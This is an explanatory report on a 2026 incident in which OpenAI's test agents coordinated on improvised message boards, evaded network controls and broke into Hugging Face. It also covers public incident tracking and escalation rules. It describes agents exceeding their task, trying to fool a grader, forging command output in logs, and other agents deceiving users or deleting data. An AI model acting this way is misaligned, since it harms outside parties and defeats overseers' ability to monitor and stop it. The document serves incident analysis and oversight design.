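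## The Hugging Face incident: which signs were seen and when

In July 2026 OpenAI was not monitoring its agents' chains of thought during hacking tests, but its staff had seen signs of trouble weeks before those agents broke into Hugging Face. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

A company can fail to act on a warning sign at four points. It may keep no record of what happened (recording). Nobody may notice the sign or understand what it means (recognition). People may notice it but not connect it to other evidence or tell the colleagues who have that evidence (linking). Or they may understand it fairly well and still let the agents continue (decision).

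| Date in 2026 | Sign | OpenAI's response at the time | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note in OpenAI's internal software store, asking other agents for a missing file | None known | Recognition |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using such notes as a message board, and sees forbidden internet access | None known outside the team | Linking |
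| 27 June | A security tool detects agents scanning the research network | Staff trace the scanning to a hacking test and let the test run | Decision |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity knocks out the software store, and responders find that agents have administrator rights | Staff rebuild the store, close the hole and resume the tests on 7 July | Linking and decision |
| 8–10 July | Agents start a new message board, reach the internet and share leaked Hugging Face credentials | None known | Recognition |
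| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None known | Recognition |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by unknown AI agents | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its data is safe | Linking |
| 19 July | A security tool detects unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Staff investigate, stop the tests and make the connection on 20 July | None, but the alert came after the attack |

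The last column does not list recording because OpenAI had kept most of the evidence. METR found that most of the transcripts it examined lacked a small part of the agent's activity, but investigators could still trace the agents' use of the software store back to April, so better records alone would probably not have prevented the attack.

### What staff knew before the attack

On 26 May, some agents reached the internet through the software store. Others, in an unrelated run, used leaked credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this repository was connected to the July attack. Its internal team had seen agents communicate and get onto the internet without permission, but six weeks later the leaders of incident response did not know that the message board existed.

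The alert of 27 June shows how an innocent explanation can make a sign look harmless. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to scan things, so an agent doing the test properly is almost as likely to scan as one breaking out of it. The responders also found the message board, which was stronger evidence of a breakout because the test gave isolated agents no reason to talk to each other.

The decision to resume testing on 7 July is harder to explain. Two days earlier, staff had learned that agents in a test had taken over one of the company's servers. Staff removed the shared credential that the agents had exploited, blocked the vulnerable route and reported the flaw to the software's maker. This was a sensible response to a security flaw, but it left in place a model that had spent over a week using its administrator access and would look for another flaw.

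The rebuilt store came online early on 6 July, and within 12 hours someone or something had tried three times to reach outside addresses through it, without success. Agents reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuild, and OpenAI had paused its hacking tests for much of that time. On 9 July the network controls blocked another agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then found a way round them. OpenAI's list of key events contains no alert from that blocked attempt, or from anything else between 5 and 19 July.

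OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The reference to hindsight is fair for May, when a single agent asking for a file might have looked like a curiosity. By 5 July, staff needed much less hindsight to see that they should respond.

### The gaps in days and hours

An agent first ran a command on Hugging Face's systems at 16:07 on 11 July (all times are UTC). The intervals on either side of that command are very different from the pace of the attack itself:

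- From the internal team's observation to the first command: about 46 days.
- From the first command to OpenAI's recognition that the agents were its own: about 9 days.
- From one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of linked machines: under 13 hours.

In nine days, agents working at that speed could have made the same climb 16 times.

The 46 days somewhat overstate how much warning OpenAI had. The company gives only an approximate date for the observation, and one agent breaking a rule in May was poor evidence that others would attack another company in July. Later signs were stronger but left less time. Agents extracted the first secrets from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July, before they had run any command there. Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials, but it could not make copied data private again, so it is reasonable to measure lead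 time up to that point:

| Sign | Time left before the first secrets leaked |
|---|---|
| Alert about scanning, 27 June | About 2 weeks |
| Security investigation, 5 July | 5 days |
| New message board, 8 July | 2½ days |
| Agents share working Hugging Face credentials, 10 July | 19 hours |

Even 19 hours would have been enough if OpenAI had responded as quickly as it did on 19 July, when responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert. But in those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's sensors, and took full control of one of the underlying machines.

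### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face was much faster, and cut the agents off on 13 July, about 46 hours after their first command. It uses a language model to separate real threats from the daily noise in its security alerts, and says that connecting several of these alerts exposed the intrusion.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the company's later technical report, reports that several security systems produced signals during the attack, but Hugging Face did not connect them or raise their severity in time. Most of the attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

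Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, and Fortune (2026) reports that most of them failed. Each failure gave the defenders another chance to notice the agents, but the failures also made it harder to pick out the actions that worked.

Much of this record came from the agents' own logs. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it retrieved them from an outside machine the agents had used as a base. The agents had encrypted much of their traffic, and according to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators eventually found. Hugging Face would have had far less evidence if the agents had erased the logs from the outside machine.

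A break-in was easier to recognize at Hugging Face than at OpenAI. Nobody is supposed to be hacking Hugging Face's production servers, so an agent stealing credentials there has few innocent explanations. OpenAI was monitoring thousands of agents that it had told to hack, so it had to distinguish a real break-in from the hacking it had assigned.

### How the companies made the connection

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent system, apparently built on software for security research, had carried out many thousands of actions. OpenAI had discovered on 5 July that its own agents had taken over a server during a security test, yet it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its data. OpenAI's report mentions no check of its own agents until the alert on 19 July.

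That alert concerned a separate attack, on OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it already had, because someone had used them in the attack. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's software store in its own investigation.

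Each company therefore had part of the answer. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find its part.

OpenAI's first public statement, on 21 July, gave a more flattering impression by saying that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally" (OpenAI, 2026). The team did discover its agents' activity on OpenAI's systems, but Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion on its own servers six days earlier. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, judged OpenAI's monitoring inadequate. That judgement is fair for 8 to 13 July but fits the earlier period less well, because a tool raised the alarm on 27 June and people chose to let the test continue.

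### What METR and Redwood Research found

METR and Redwood's investigators examined what the agents did, why they did it and how they worked together. They agreed with OpenAI not to examine its safeguards or its own investigation, so the public account of how OpenAI missed the signs comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents behind the 70,000 messages and files joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could also use.

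METR also revised the usual explanation of the motive, which was Hugging Face's inference that the agents came to steal the test's solutions. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the right answers without solving the tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained those answers, so they spent most of their effort trying to fool it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

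The evidence on motive is fairly rough. An AI model classified 100 of the agents by their main reason for joining the attack. It labelled about 60% as interested in the scorer and 30% as interested in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators did not check these labels closely, and the two motives overlap, since the records could also reveal how the scorer worked.

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but few let this stop them.

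Chance may have helped to limit the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, and by early that morning all 11 agents that METR ranked as the main coordinators had stopped. METR doesn't know why, but it suspects that an outside process ended their runs. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so this was not a response to it. Activity had already fallen considerably by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

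### Whether the agents altered the logs

METR found forged passages in about 7% of transcripts. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". According to OpenAI's report, published the same day, none of the attempts OpenAI observed had affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive.

Both statements can be true if OpenAI means that the agents never rewrote a log after the system had saved it. METR looked for successful cases of this and found none either. The forgeries happened earlier, while the agent's tools were running a command and returning its output, so the log accurately stored a false account.

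OpenAI could also mean that its monitors read some other, unaffected record, but it doesn't describe one. METR received its transcripts from OpenAI and treated them as the real record. If the monitors would have read the same transcripts, OpenAI's statement is misleading, because those passages show commands that never ran.

The practical difference in July was small. Every forgery that METR found was an obvious, small-scale test, and the agent's preparations for it were visible in the transcript, so a monitor that read the whole run could have caught them. But once a forgery was in place, the agent could have hidden what it did next.

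METR could not rule out subtler forgeries. Its automated search missed some known cases, and it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, but found no case of it lying. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so it had no chance to question the statement about the logs.

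### Whether today's monitor would have caught it

OpenAI's claim that its current monitor would have paged staff more than a day ahead is plausible for this attack, even allowing for hindsight. To give that much warning, the monitor would have had to page staff by early on 10 July. By then, agents had been using the new message board for about a day and a half and writing openly about what they were doing.

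The number of agents involved would also have made the attack easier to spot. METR counted 53 agents posting on the main board within three hours of its first message. Suppose that OpenAI was running 30,000 agents at the time, and that its monitor had a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.1% (these three figures are invented):

true flags = 53 × 0.9 ≈ 48

false flags = 29,947 × 0.001 ≈ 30

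More than half of the flags would be real, and dozens of them would mention the same message board. If only one agent had misbehaved, there would be at most one real flag among about 30 false ones. So a monitor that would have caught July's attack could still miss a lone agent doing the same thing.

Paging staff also achieves little unless they act. They could have stopped the tests with most of a day to spare if they had responded as they did on 19 July, but the tests would have continued if they had responded as they did on 27 June. OpenAI has since told staff to pause an activity unless they can quickly show that the alert is false. That instruction would matter here at least as much as the better monitor.

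When OpenAI searched old transcripts from training runs that helped produce the research model, it found that agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch. The share of runs with unauthorised messages stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. As a harder test of its present monitor, OpenAI could run it over everything its agents did in May and June, and publish when it would first have correctly paged someone and how many false pages would have come before that. To reduce the benefit of hindsight, OpenAI could also try the monitor, unchanged, on another company's incidents.

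### The other incidents that summer

Anthropic found its own intrusions mainly by searching old transcripts after the Hugging Face attack became public, and it discovered the January intrusion about seven months after it happened. Anthropic had recorded the intrusions, but nobody had recognised them at the time.

In the UK AI Security Institute's open-source case, the project's maintainer could stop the agent without seeing a transcript because the agent needed a person to accept its code. This kind of check works only when an agent's plan requires a person's consent, and the attack on Hugging Face did not require it.

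These incidents also make OpenAI's experience look less unusual. METR notes that improvised message boards have appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents. Hugging Face's disclosure prompted OpenAI's customer inquiry and, after OpenAI came forward, Anthropic's search. By publishing what had happened to it, Hugging Face helped uncover cases it knew nothing about.

### A rare accident or a warning of worse

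OpenAI attributes the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, a model that kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents that misled it. METR investigator Ajeya Cotra took a more serious view and doubted that another warning as clear would come in time.

Several facts support OpenAI's reading. The research model was never meant for release. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its coding product cut the rate at which agents attacked outside infrastructure to less than 1% of its previous level. The damage was also limited, since the only customer content the agents accessed at Hugging Face was five datasets that appeared to contain material related to hacking tests, according to the company's summary quoted by Schneier.

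But OpenAI's three causes were not independent. If each were present in 10% of tests and they had nothing to do with each other, all three would coincide in only 0.1%. In fact, one led to the next. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there:

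(0.93 / 0.22) ÷ (0.07 / 0.78) ≈ 47

Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to join the board. OpenAI trains models to be persistent because persistence is useful, and it admits that it cannot make sure every training task is solvable. Developers should therefore expect persistent agents to be given unsolvable tasks again. Something similar happened within days, on 19 July, when agents running on a different internal model used material the earlier agents had left to regain administrator access to OpenAI's software store.

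The evidence favours Cotra's view of how serious the incident was, at least for tests and training runs where developers switch safeguards off. It is less informative about her forecast. OpenAI's experiments are a reason to expect fewer such attacks from its ordinary products, but the company ran them itself and calls them preliminary.

In August, Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under American computer crime law. On 16 November, California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The state could cite as warning signs the alert of 27 June and the server takeover that staff discovered on 5 July. OpenAI could reply that its staff had fixed the flaw they knew about and that the agents then found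 a new one.

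## What can be seen of agents outside the companies

Hugging Face learned about OpenAI's agents because the agents attacked its servers. Most agents do nothing that conspicuous. They work for customers on laptops, office servers and rented machines, and when one misbehaves, often only its user sees it. Some users post what they saw on social media, and researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience have collected such posts going back to October 2025.

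### Finding incidents on social media

Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts made between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. A post had to mention AI, contain a word suggesting either deceit or a shocked reaction, and include an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. The researchers wanted posts that came with a transcript, usually as a screenshot, because a bare complaint is hard to check. They narrowed the results in stages:

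| Stage | Method | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Keywords, plus an image or chatbot link | 3,391,950 posts |
| Screening | A cheap AI model discarded clearly irrelevant posts and kept borderline ones | 183,420 reports |
| Scoring | Claude Opus 4.6 read each post and its images and gave a score from 0 to 9; a 5 or more counted as credible | 895 reports |
| Merging | Software grouped posts about the same event, and the researchers checked 14 viral cases by hand | 698 incidents |

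A claim without evidence scores 2. A score of 5 requires clear evidence that an AI system acted against its user's wishes or concealed something, and a suspicious explanation must be more plausible than an innocent one. A 9 requires verifiable evidence of serious misbehaviour that was strategic, covert and not prompted by the user.

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6 and 29 scored 7. One incident, in which an agent attacked a matplotlib maintainer in a blog post, scored 8, and none scored 9. Many were small but strange. Claude wrote itself a message approving the launch of a website, launched it, and then told the user that the user had written the message. Another user asked an agent running on the Chinese model Kimi to start Claude Opus. The agent failed to do so and pretended to be Opus for seven hours.

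No case scored 9, but this is only mildly reassuring because the score combines how serious the behaviour was with how good the evidence is. A grave case known only from a cropped screenshot might score 5, because anyone can edit a screenshot.

### Whether the scores can be trusted

Two experts scored 52 posts by hand, and nine AI models then scored the same posts three times each. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

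κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Larger disagreements count for more, so a gap of three points weighs nine times as much as a gap of one. Agreement between the two experts was 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the models, reached 0.77 agreement with the experts' consensus.

This does not mean Claude is a better judge than a person. The consensus was mostly an average of the two experts' scores, and an average is steadier than one person's scores, so it is easier to agree with. If kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, a third expert as consistent as the first two would agree with their average at about 0.76 (0.70 / √0.85), which is about how well Claude did.

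The test also used only 52 posts, far too few to detect an error rate as low as 0.25%. Even that rate would matter, because only about 1 in 200 of the screened reports scored 5 or more. If Claude wrongly passed 0.25% of the rest, about 460 of the 895 reports, or roughly half, would be false.

Even a perfect score would be a judgement about a post, which may leave out what the user had told the agent. Some of the evidence also consists of confessions that models made after users accused them. One coding assistant claimed to have fixed a fault, faked data to make the repair look real, and explained that it did so "so you'd stop being angry". The fake data is good evidence of deception, but the explanation is much weaker evidence because models tend to go along with what an angry user suggests.

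The incidents that did the most damage were often the hardest to attribute to misalignment. In one, Claude Code deleted a company's live infrastructure, including two and a half years of students' work. The AI Incident Database's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026) appears to describe the same event. It reprints a blog post by the owner, who takes the blame in the title. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that poor understanding of instructions may explain such deletions better than scheming does.

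### What the rise in incidents shows

The researchers counted 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. Some of the rise came from people posting more. The number of reports that passed the screening rose 1.7-fold, and the number of posts that mentioned AI along with any negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. But the share of reports that passed the screening and were credible incidents also grew, from 0.2% of those that passed to 0.6%.

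The count is a product of four things:

incidents counted = sessions × share with misbehaviour × share of those that users notice × share of those that users post

If agents ran three times as many sessions in the last month as in the first, and users posted 1.6 times as large a share of what they noticed, the count would rise 4.8-fold with no change in how agents behave. The comparison with other posts cannot rule this out, because many of the people who complain about AI online are chatbot users, while agent use was growing quickly from a small base. OpenClaw, free software for running an agent with access to a user's email and files, appeared in November 2025, and several companies released models better suited to agent work during the same months.

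The centre set up its Loss of Control Observatory in February 2026, with money from the UK AI Security Institute, to continue the count. The Observatory recorded 158 incidents in June and 306 in July, and had identified 1,664 by 9 August, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese report on its figures. Incidents averaged 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March.

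These later figures make the earlier rise harder to interpret. June averaged 5.3 incidents a day, half the March peak. People probably did not halve their use of agents between March and June, and it would be odd if agents had become half as likely to misbehave and then got worse again in July. Changes in what users noticed and posted could more easily explain a swing of this size. The Hugging Face attack became public in mid-July, which gave users a reason to check their own agents more closely and post what they found. New models may also have contributed.

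Each explanation could be tested with data that outsiders mostly lack:

| Possible cause of a rise | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| Agents misbehave more often | One unchanged monitor, run every month on a random sample of sessions |
| People use agents more | Monthly sessions and hours of use for each model |
| Newer models behave differently | Incidents per session for an old model and its successor, on similar tasks |
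| Users post more | A fixed panel of users who report every month, including when nothing went wrong |

Tracking an old model would be especially useful. If its parameters stay the same but its incidents per session rise, the cause must be its users, its tools or the tasks people give it. Developers already have most of this data for their own services. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that the Observatory wants AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents. To explain a trend, the companies would also have to disclose how much people use each model.

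### Why a well-hidden agent is never counted

An incident reaches the Observatory only if a user notices it, realises that it is unusual, saves the evidence and is free to publish it. If an agent hides its behaviour well, the user doesn't notice. If agents became better at hiding and users noticed half as many cases, the count would halve even though the agents behaved no better.

Some of the 698 incidents were long-running deceptions. For several months, xAI's Grok told a user that human teams were reviewing the user's edits to Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia, and gave ticket numbers and waiting times. No such review system existed. The study includes the case because the user eventually challenged Grok. Nobody knows how many similar deceptions are still going on.

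Cases that developers and testers collect have a similar bias. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Two came anonymously from companies, and METR found the other 18 in its own tests. Anthropic's large share reflects how much it publishes more than how its agents behave, so ranking companies by these numbers would penalize them for publishing more.

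In 5 of the 44 cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. METR found no case in which an agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44. But an agent that erased the evidence would be among the least likely to appear in such a list, and METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

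### Incident databases

Two older collections cover AI failures of every kind. Editors of the AI Incident Database, a public archive, write entries based on news stories, blog posts and submissions. The OECD's automated monitor relies on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

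The archive is often slow to add incidents. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, and ignored her orders to stop. The archive added the case more than two months later. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the batch that included it. Only 11 of the 148 entries added from May to July concern agents, cybersecurity or "operational misuse", and some of those 11 are about criminals using AI, such as a ransomware operator. The Observatory counted 306 incidents in July alone.

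Atherton warns that the numbers don't measure how often harms occur. About 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, more than are in the group on agents and cybersecurity, because Atherton searched for local reports that the international press had missed. Several agent incidents from late July also arrived too late for the batch. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses AI models to sort the archive's reports into standard categories. The sorting makes the reports easier to analyse but doesn't add incidents that the editors have missed.

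The OECD's monitor can be much faster. Its entry on the Observatory's July figures, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), is dated 29 August, a day after the centre released them. But the entry records more than 300 incidents as a single event because newspapers covered them as a single story, so counting the monitor's entries would understate the number of incidents.

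Both collections depend heavily on journalists, who have little reason to write about an agent that forged one user's approval. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents they had collected. Social media fills part of this gap, but X's users include many programmers, so the study probably overstates the share of incidents that involve coding agents and misses much of what happens in hospitals, schools and government offices.

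Companies know about far more cases than any public source lists. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report from September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes. These probably include many from tests and training, which the Observatory excludes, so the figure is not directly comparable with the Observatory's total. Even serious intrusions can remain undisclosed for months. According to Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, Google announced on 18 September that Gemini models had hacked three companies' systems in May.

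### What businesses and cloud providers notice

A business that runs agents has reasons to keep an incident quiet, since its logs may contain customers' data and disclosure may embarrass it. Employees who would post a strange transcript from their own laptop may break their contract by posting one from work.

Cloud providers usually can't see an agent's reasoning, but they can notice what it does to machines and networks. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper from a team at the Chinese company Alibaba on training an agent called ROME, gives an example. Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised alarms about the team's training servers, which were probing the internal network and sending traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker. When the alarms kept returning, they compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found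 that the traffic coincided with particular runs of the agent. Without being asked to, the agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside machine in one run and had also diverted computing power to mining.

The firewall caught something that the team had not noticed in its training data, and did so without access to the agent's reasoning. But the alarm didn't identify an agent as the cause. The team worked that out from its training records, which an ordinary cloud provider would have had to request from its customer. Mining also produces distinctive traffic, while lying to a user about a repair does not. If the lying agent runs on a model from Anthropic or OpenAI, the cloud provider sees only an encrypted connection to that company, as it would with an honest agent.

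Network defenders can also set traps. In 2024 Palisade Research put a deliberately vulnerable server on the internet and hid instructions in the text it displayed to intruders. A language model may obey these instructions, whereas a simple attack script ignores them. The server also measured how quickly intruders responded, because a person takes longer than a model to read and answer. In about three months, the researchers recorded 8,130,731 attack attempts and found 8 that might have come from AI agents.

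That rate, about one in a million, is too old to be good evidence about the present. Newer data would not remove the method's other limits. It detects only agents that attack that server, and it may miss agents that ignore hidden instructions. It also doesn't show whether a detected agent was obeying or defying its operator.

### Identifiers and activity logs for agents

Websites could detect agents more easily if agents identified themselves. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) examines agent identifiers, which would let a website or another agent recognize that it was dealing with an AI agent, and might also show which one. The paper also considers activity logs, which record an agent's inputs and outputs. Investigators could use an identifier to find the agent's operator, then use the operator's log to reconstruct what the agent had done.

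A plain label is easy to fake. A browser sends each website a short text naming itself, and an agent can send the text that Chrome uses. Cryptographic signatures are harder to forge:

1. The company that runs the agent creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes.
2. The agent's software uses the private key to sign each request it sends to a website.
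3. The website looks up the public key and checks the signature.
4. If the check succeeds, the request came from someone who holds that company's private key.

OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025. That August, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, started a list of signed agents, and ChatGPT agent was one of the first four. Signing remains voluntary, and an agent that doesn't sign can still visit most websites.

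Operators also have a reason not to identify their agents, because websites may block them. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that the agent in its Comet browser disguised itself as an ordinary Chrome user while shopping on Amazon's site. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer should have the same rights as the customer. Operators would have less reason to hide their agents under a rule that let sites refuse harmful agents but not competitors' agents, although someone would have to decide which agents were harmful and which were merely competitors'.

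Identifiers would help most when an agent misbehaves openly. An identifier might have let Scott Shambaugh find out who was running the agent that attacked him. Identifiers would have helped Hugging Face less, because the agents there used stolen credentials, and an agent that breaks into a server doesn't need to sign its requests. A signature also proves only who holds the key, not whether the agent is following its instructions.

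Logging is more common than signing because businesses need logs to fix faults. Most agent software keeps some record of its work. The OpenTelemetry project, which maintains a widely used open standard for recording what software does, has been drafting a common format for agents' calls to models and tools. A common format would help investigators combine logs from several companies. But the operator normally keeps the log and decides who may read it, and giving copies to an outside body would create the same privacy problems as monitoring customers' sessions.

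### Open-weight models

A developer can monitor customers' agents because each request to the model passes through the developer's servers. People can run an open-weight model on their own machines, so their requests don't have to reach the developer. They can also leave out the monitor, which is a separate program, and retrain the model to remove its refusals. If the developer later discovers a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version but can't withdraw the copies people already have.

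The best open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated that on 3 December the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months on general benchmarks. The gap in hacking ability was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

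If the gap in hacking ability stays the same, open-weight models will be as good at hacking in about January or February 2027 as the best public models were in July 2026. That would not necessarily lead to a repeat of the Hugging Face attack, since most of the agents involved ran on an unusually persistent model that OpenAI had not released.

Many people already run agents with few restrictions. Matias and Zhang write that by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools. Half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments, and most of those could, for example, browse the web or control a computer. Some of these agents presumably use closed models, whose developers can still see the requests, so the figures don't show how many run unobserved.

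Hardware limits the problem somewhat. The largest open-weight models need far more memory than a laptop has, so most people who use them rent servers or pay a hosting company to run the model. A hosting company could monitor its customers' agents much as OpenAI monitors its own, but it would have to pay for the extra computing and might lose customers who chose an open-weight model for privacy. But smaller models run on ordinary machines, and they were enough for the University of Toronto's experimental worm.

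Matias and Zhang argue that open models and downloaded agents make independent incident reporting urgent. An independent reporting system would accept reports from people other than AI developers, which matters because the first person to notice an unmonitored agent may well be someone it has harmed.

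## When a sign must be reported and who can stop an agent

Someone who sees an agent misbehave has to judge whether the sign is serious enough to report, and may then have to find a person with the authority to stop the agent. People can settle both questions in advance by agreeing on an alarm threshold, an observation that triggers a set action such as paging a manager or pausing a test. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from public health. Countries must report any case of smallpox to the World Health Organization, so no official has to decide whether one patient amounts to an outbreak.

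### Acting early or waiting for proof

A threshold that reacts to weak signs interrupts a lot of harmless work, but one that waits for proof may leave too little time to act. As a rough rule, a pause is worthwhile if

probability that the sign is real × damage the pause would prevent > cost of the pause

In an invented example, pausing a test costs $20,000 in idle computers and staff time, and would prevent $2 million of damage if the agent were breaking out. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance of a breakout is above 1%.

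At that threshold, as many as 99 in 100 pauses could be unnecessary. Every pause visibly disrupts a team's work, but nobody sees the damage that a justified pause prevents. Staff will therefore tend to press for a higher threshold, even if the low one is right.

Checking a sign before acting can improve the decision, but the time available depends on the agent. OpenAI's agents took almost 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face machine to control of several clusters, so half an hour of checking would have used up little of that time. The agent at PocketOS needed only nine seconds, which left no time for such a check.

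In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, citing the July attack and preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

### OpenAI's rule for pausing

The same announcement set out what should happen when a monitor finds something:

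1. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system surfacing concerning activity.
2. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
3. Those teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false.
4. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The new rule reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June, the staff on call let the hacking test continue although they had found agents using a message board. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false, which would have been hard after that discovery. They might still have closed the alert by arguing that scanning is normal in a hacking test, so the rule depends partly on which explanations staff accept.

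In the attack on OpenAI's own systems, a faster response could have stopped the agents before they read the company's stored secrets. According to OpenAI's timeline, the alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. The agents began reading the secrets at about 14:43. If the new rule had covered that alert, it would have required a pause by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before then.

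The rule works only if the monitors detect the activity and someone responds to the alert. In August, OpenAI was still building a system to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

Carrying out a stop also took time in July. On 20 July OpenAI recognised its agents' part in the attack, and by 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models. On 29 July it shut down another version it had missed. In November the company introduced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, according to its *Safety* news page. Research workloads now stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the work stops automatically.

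### Thresholds in the companies' safety frameworks

An internet connection is something a monitor can observe. Most thresholds in companies' published frameworks instead describe what a model is capable of. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, has three tiers for loss of control:

- **Tier 1:** the model completes complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios.
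- **Tier 2:** it roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought.
- **Tier 3:** it surpasses the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading human control.

OpenAI calls most of this scale exploratory. Tier 2 is an awkward alarm because a model that reliably evades detection is hard to catch. Researchers can test for this ability by asking a model to hide something they already know about, but the test can fail if the model deliberately underperforms. The agents that attacked Hugging Face might not have met the Tier 2 description, since many discussed their plans openly in their chains of thought.

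OpenAI's main safety document, the Preparedness Framework, contained even less about misaligned behaviour. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* put sandbagging, autonomous replication and undermining safeguards in "research categories", risks the company was studying but not yet tracking against thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

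Other developers have set broad thresholds. In the 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind asks whether a model has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that, without further safeguards, the company cannot rule out the model undermining human control. Anthropic makes a case in periodic risk reports for how likely its models are to cause serious harm through misalignment. An engineer on call could not use either approach to decide whether to stop an agent that has just left a note for other agents.

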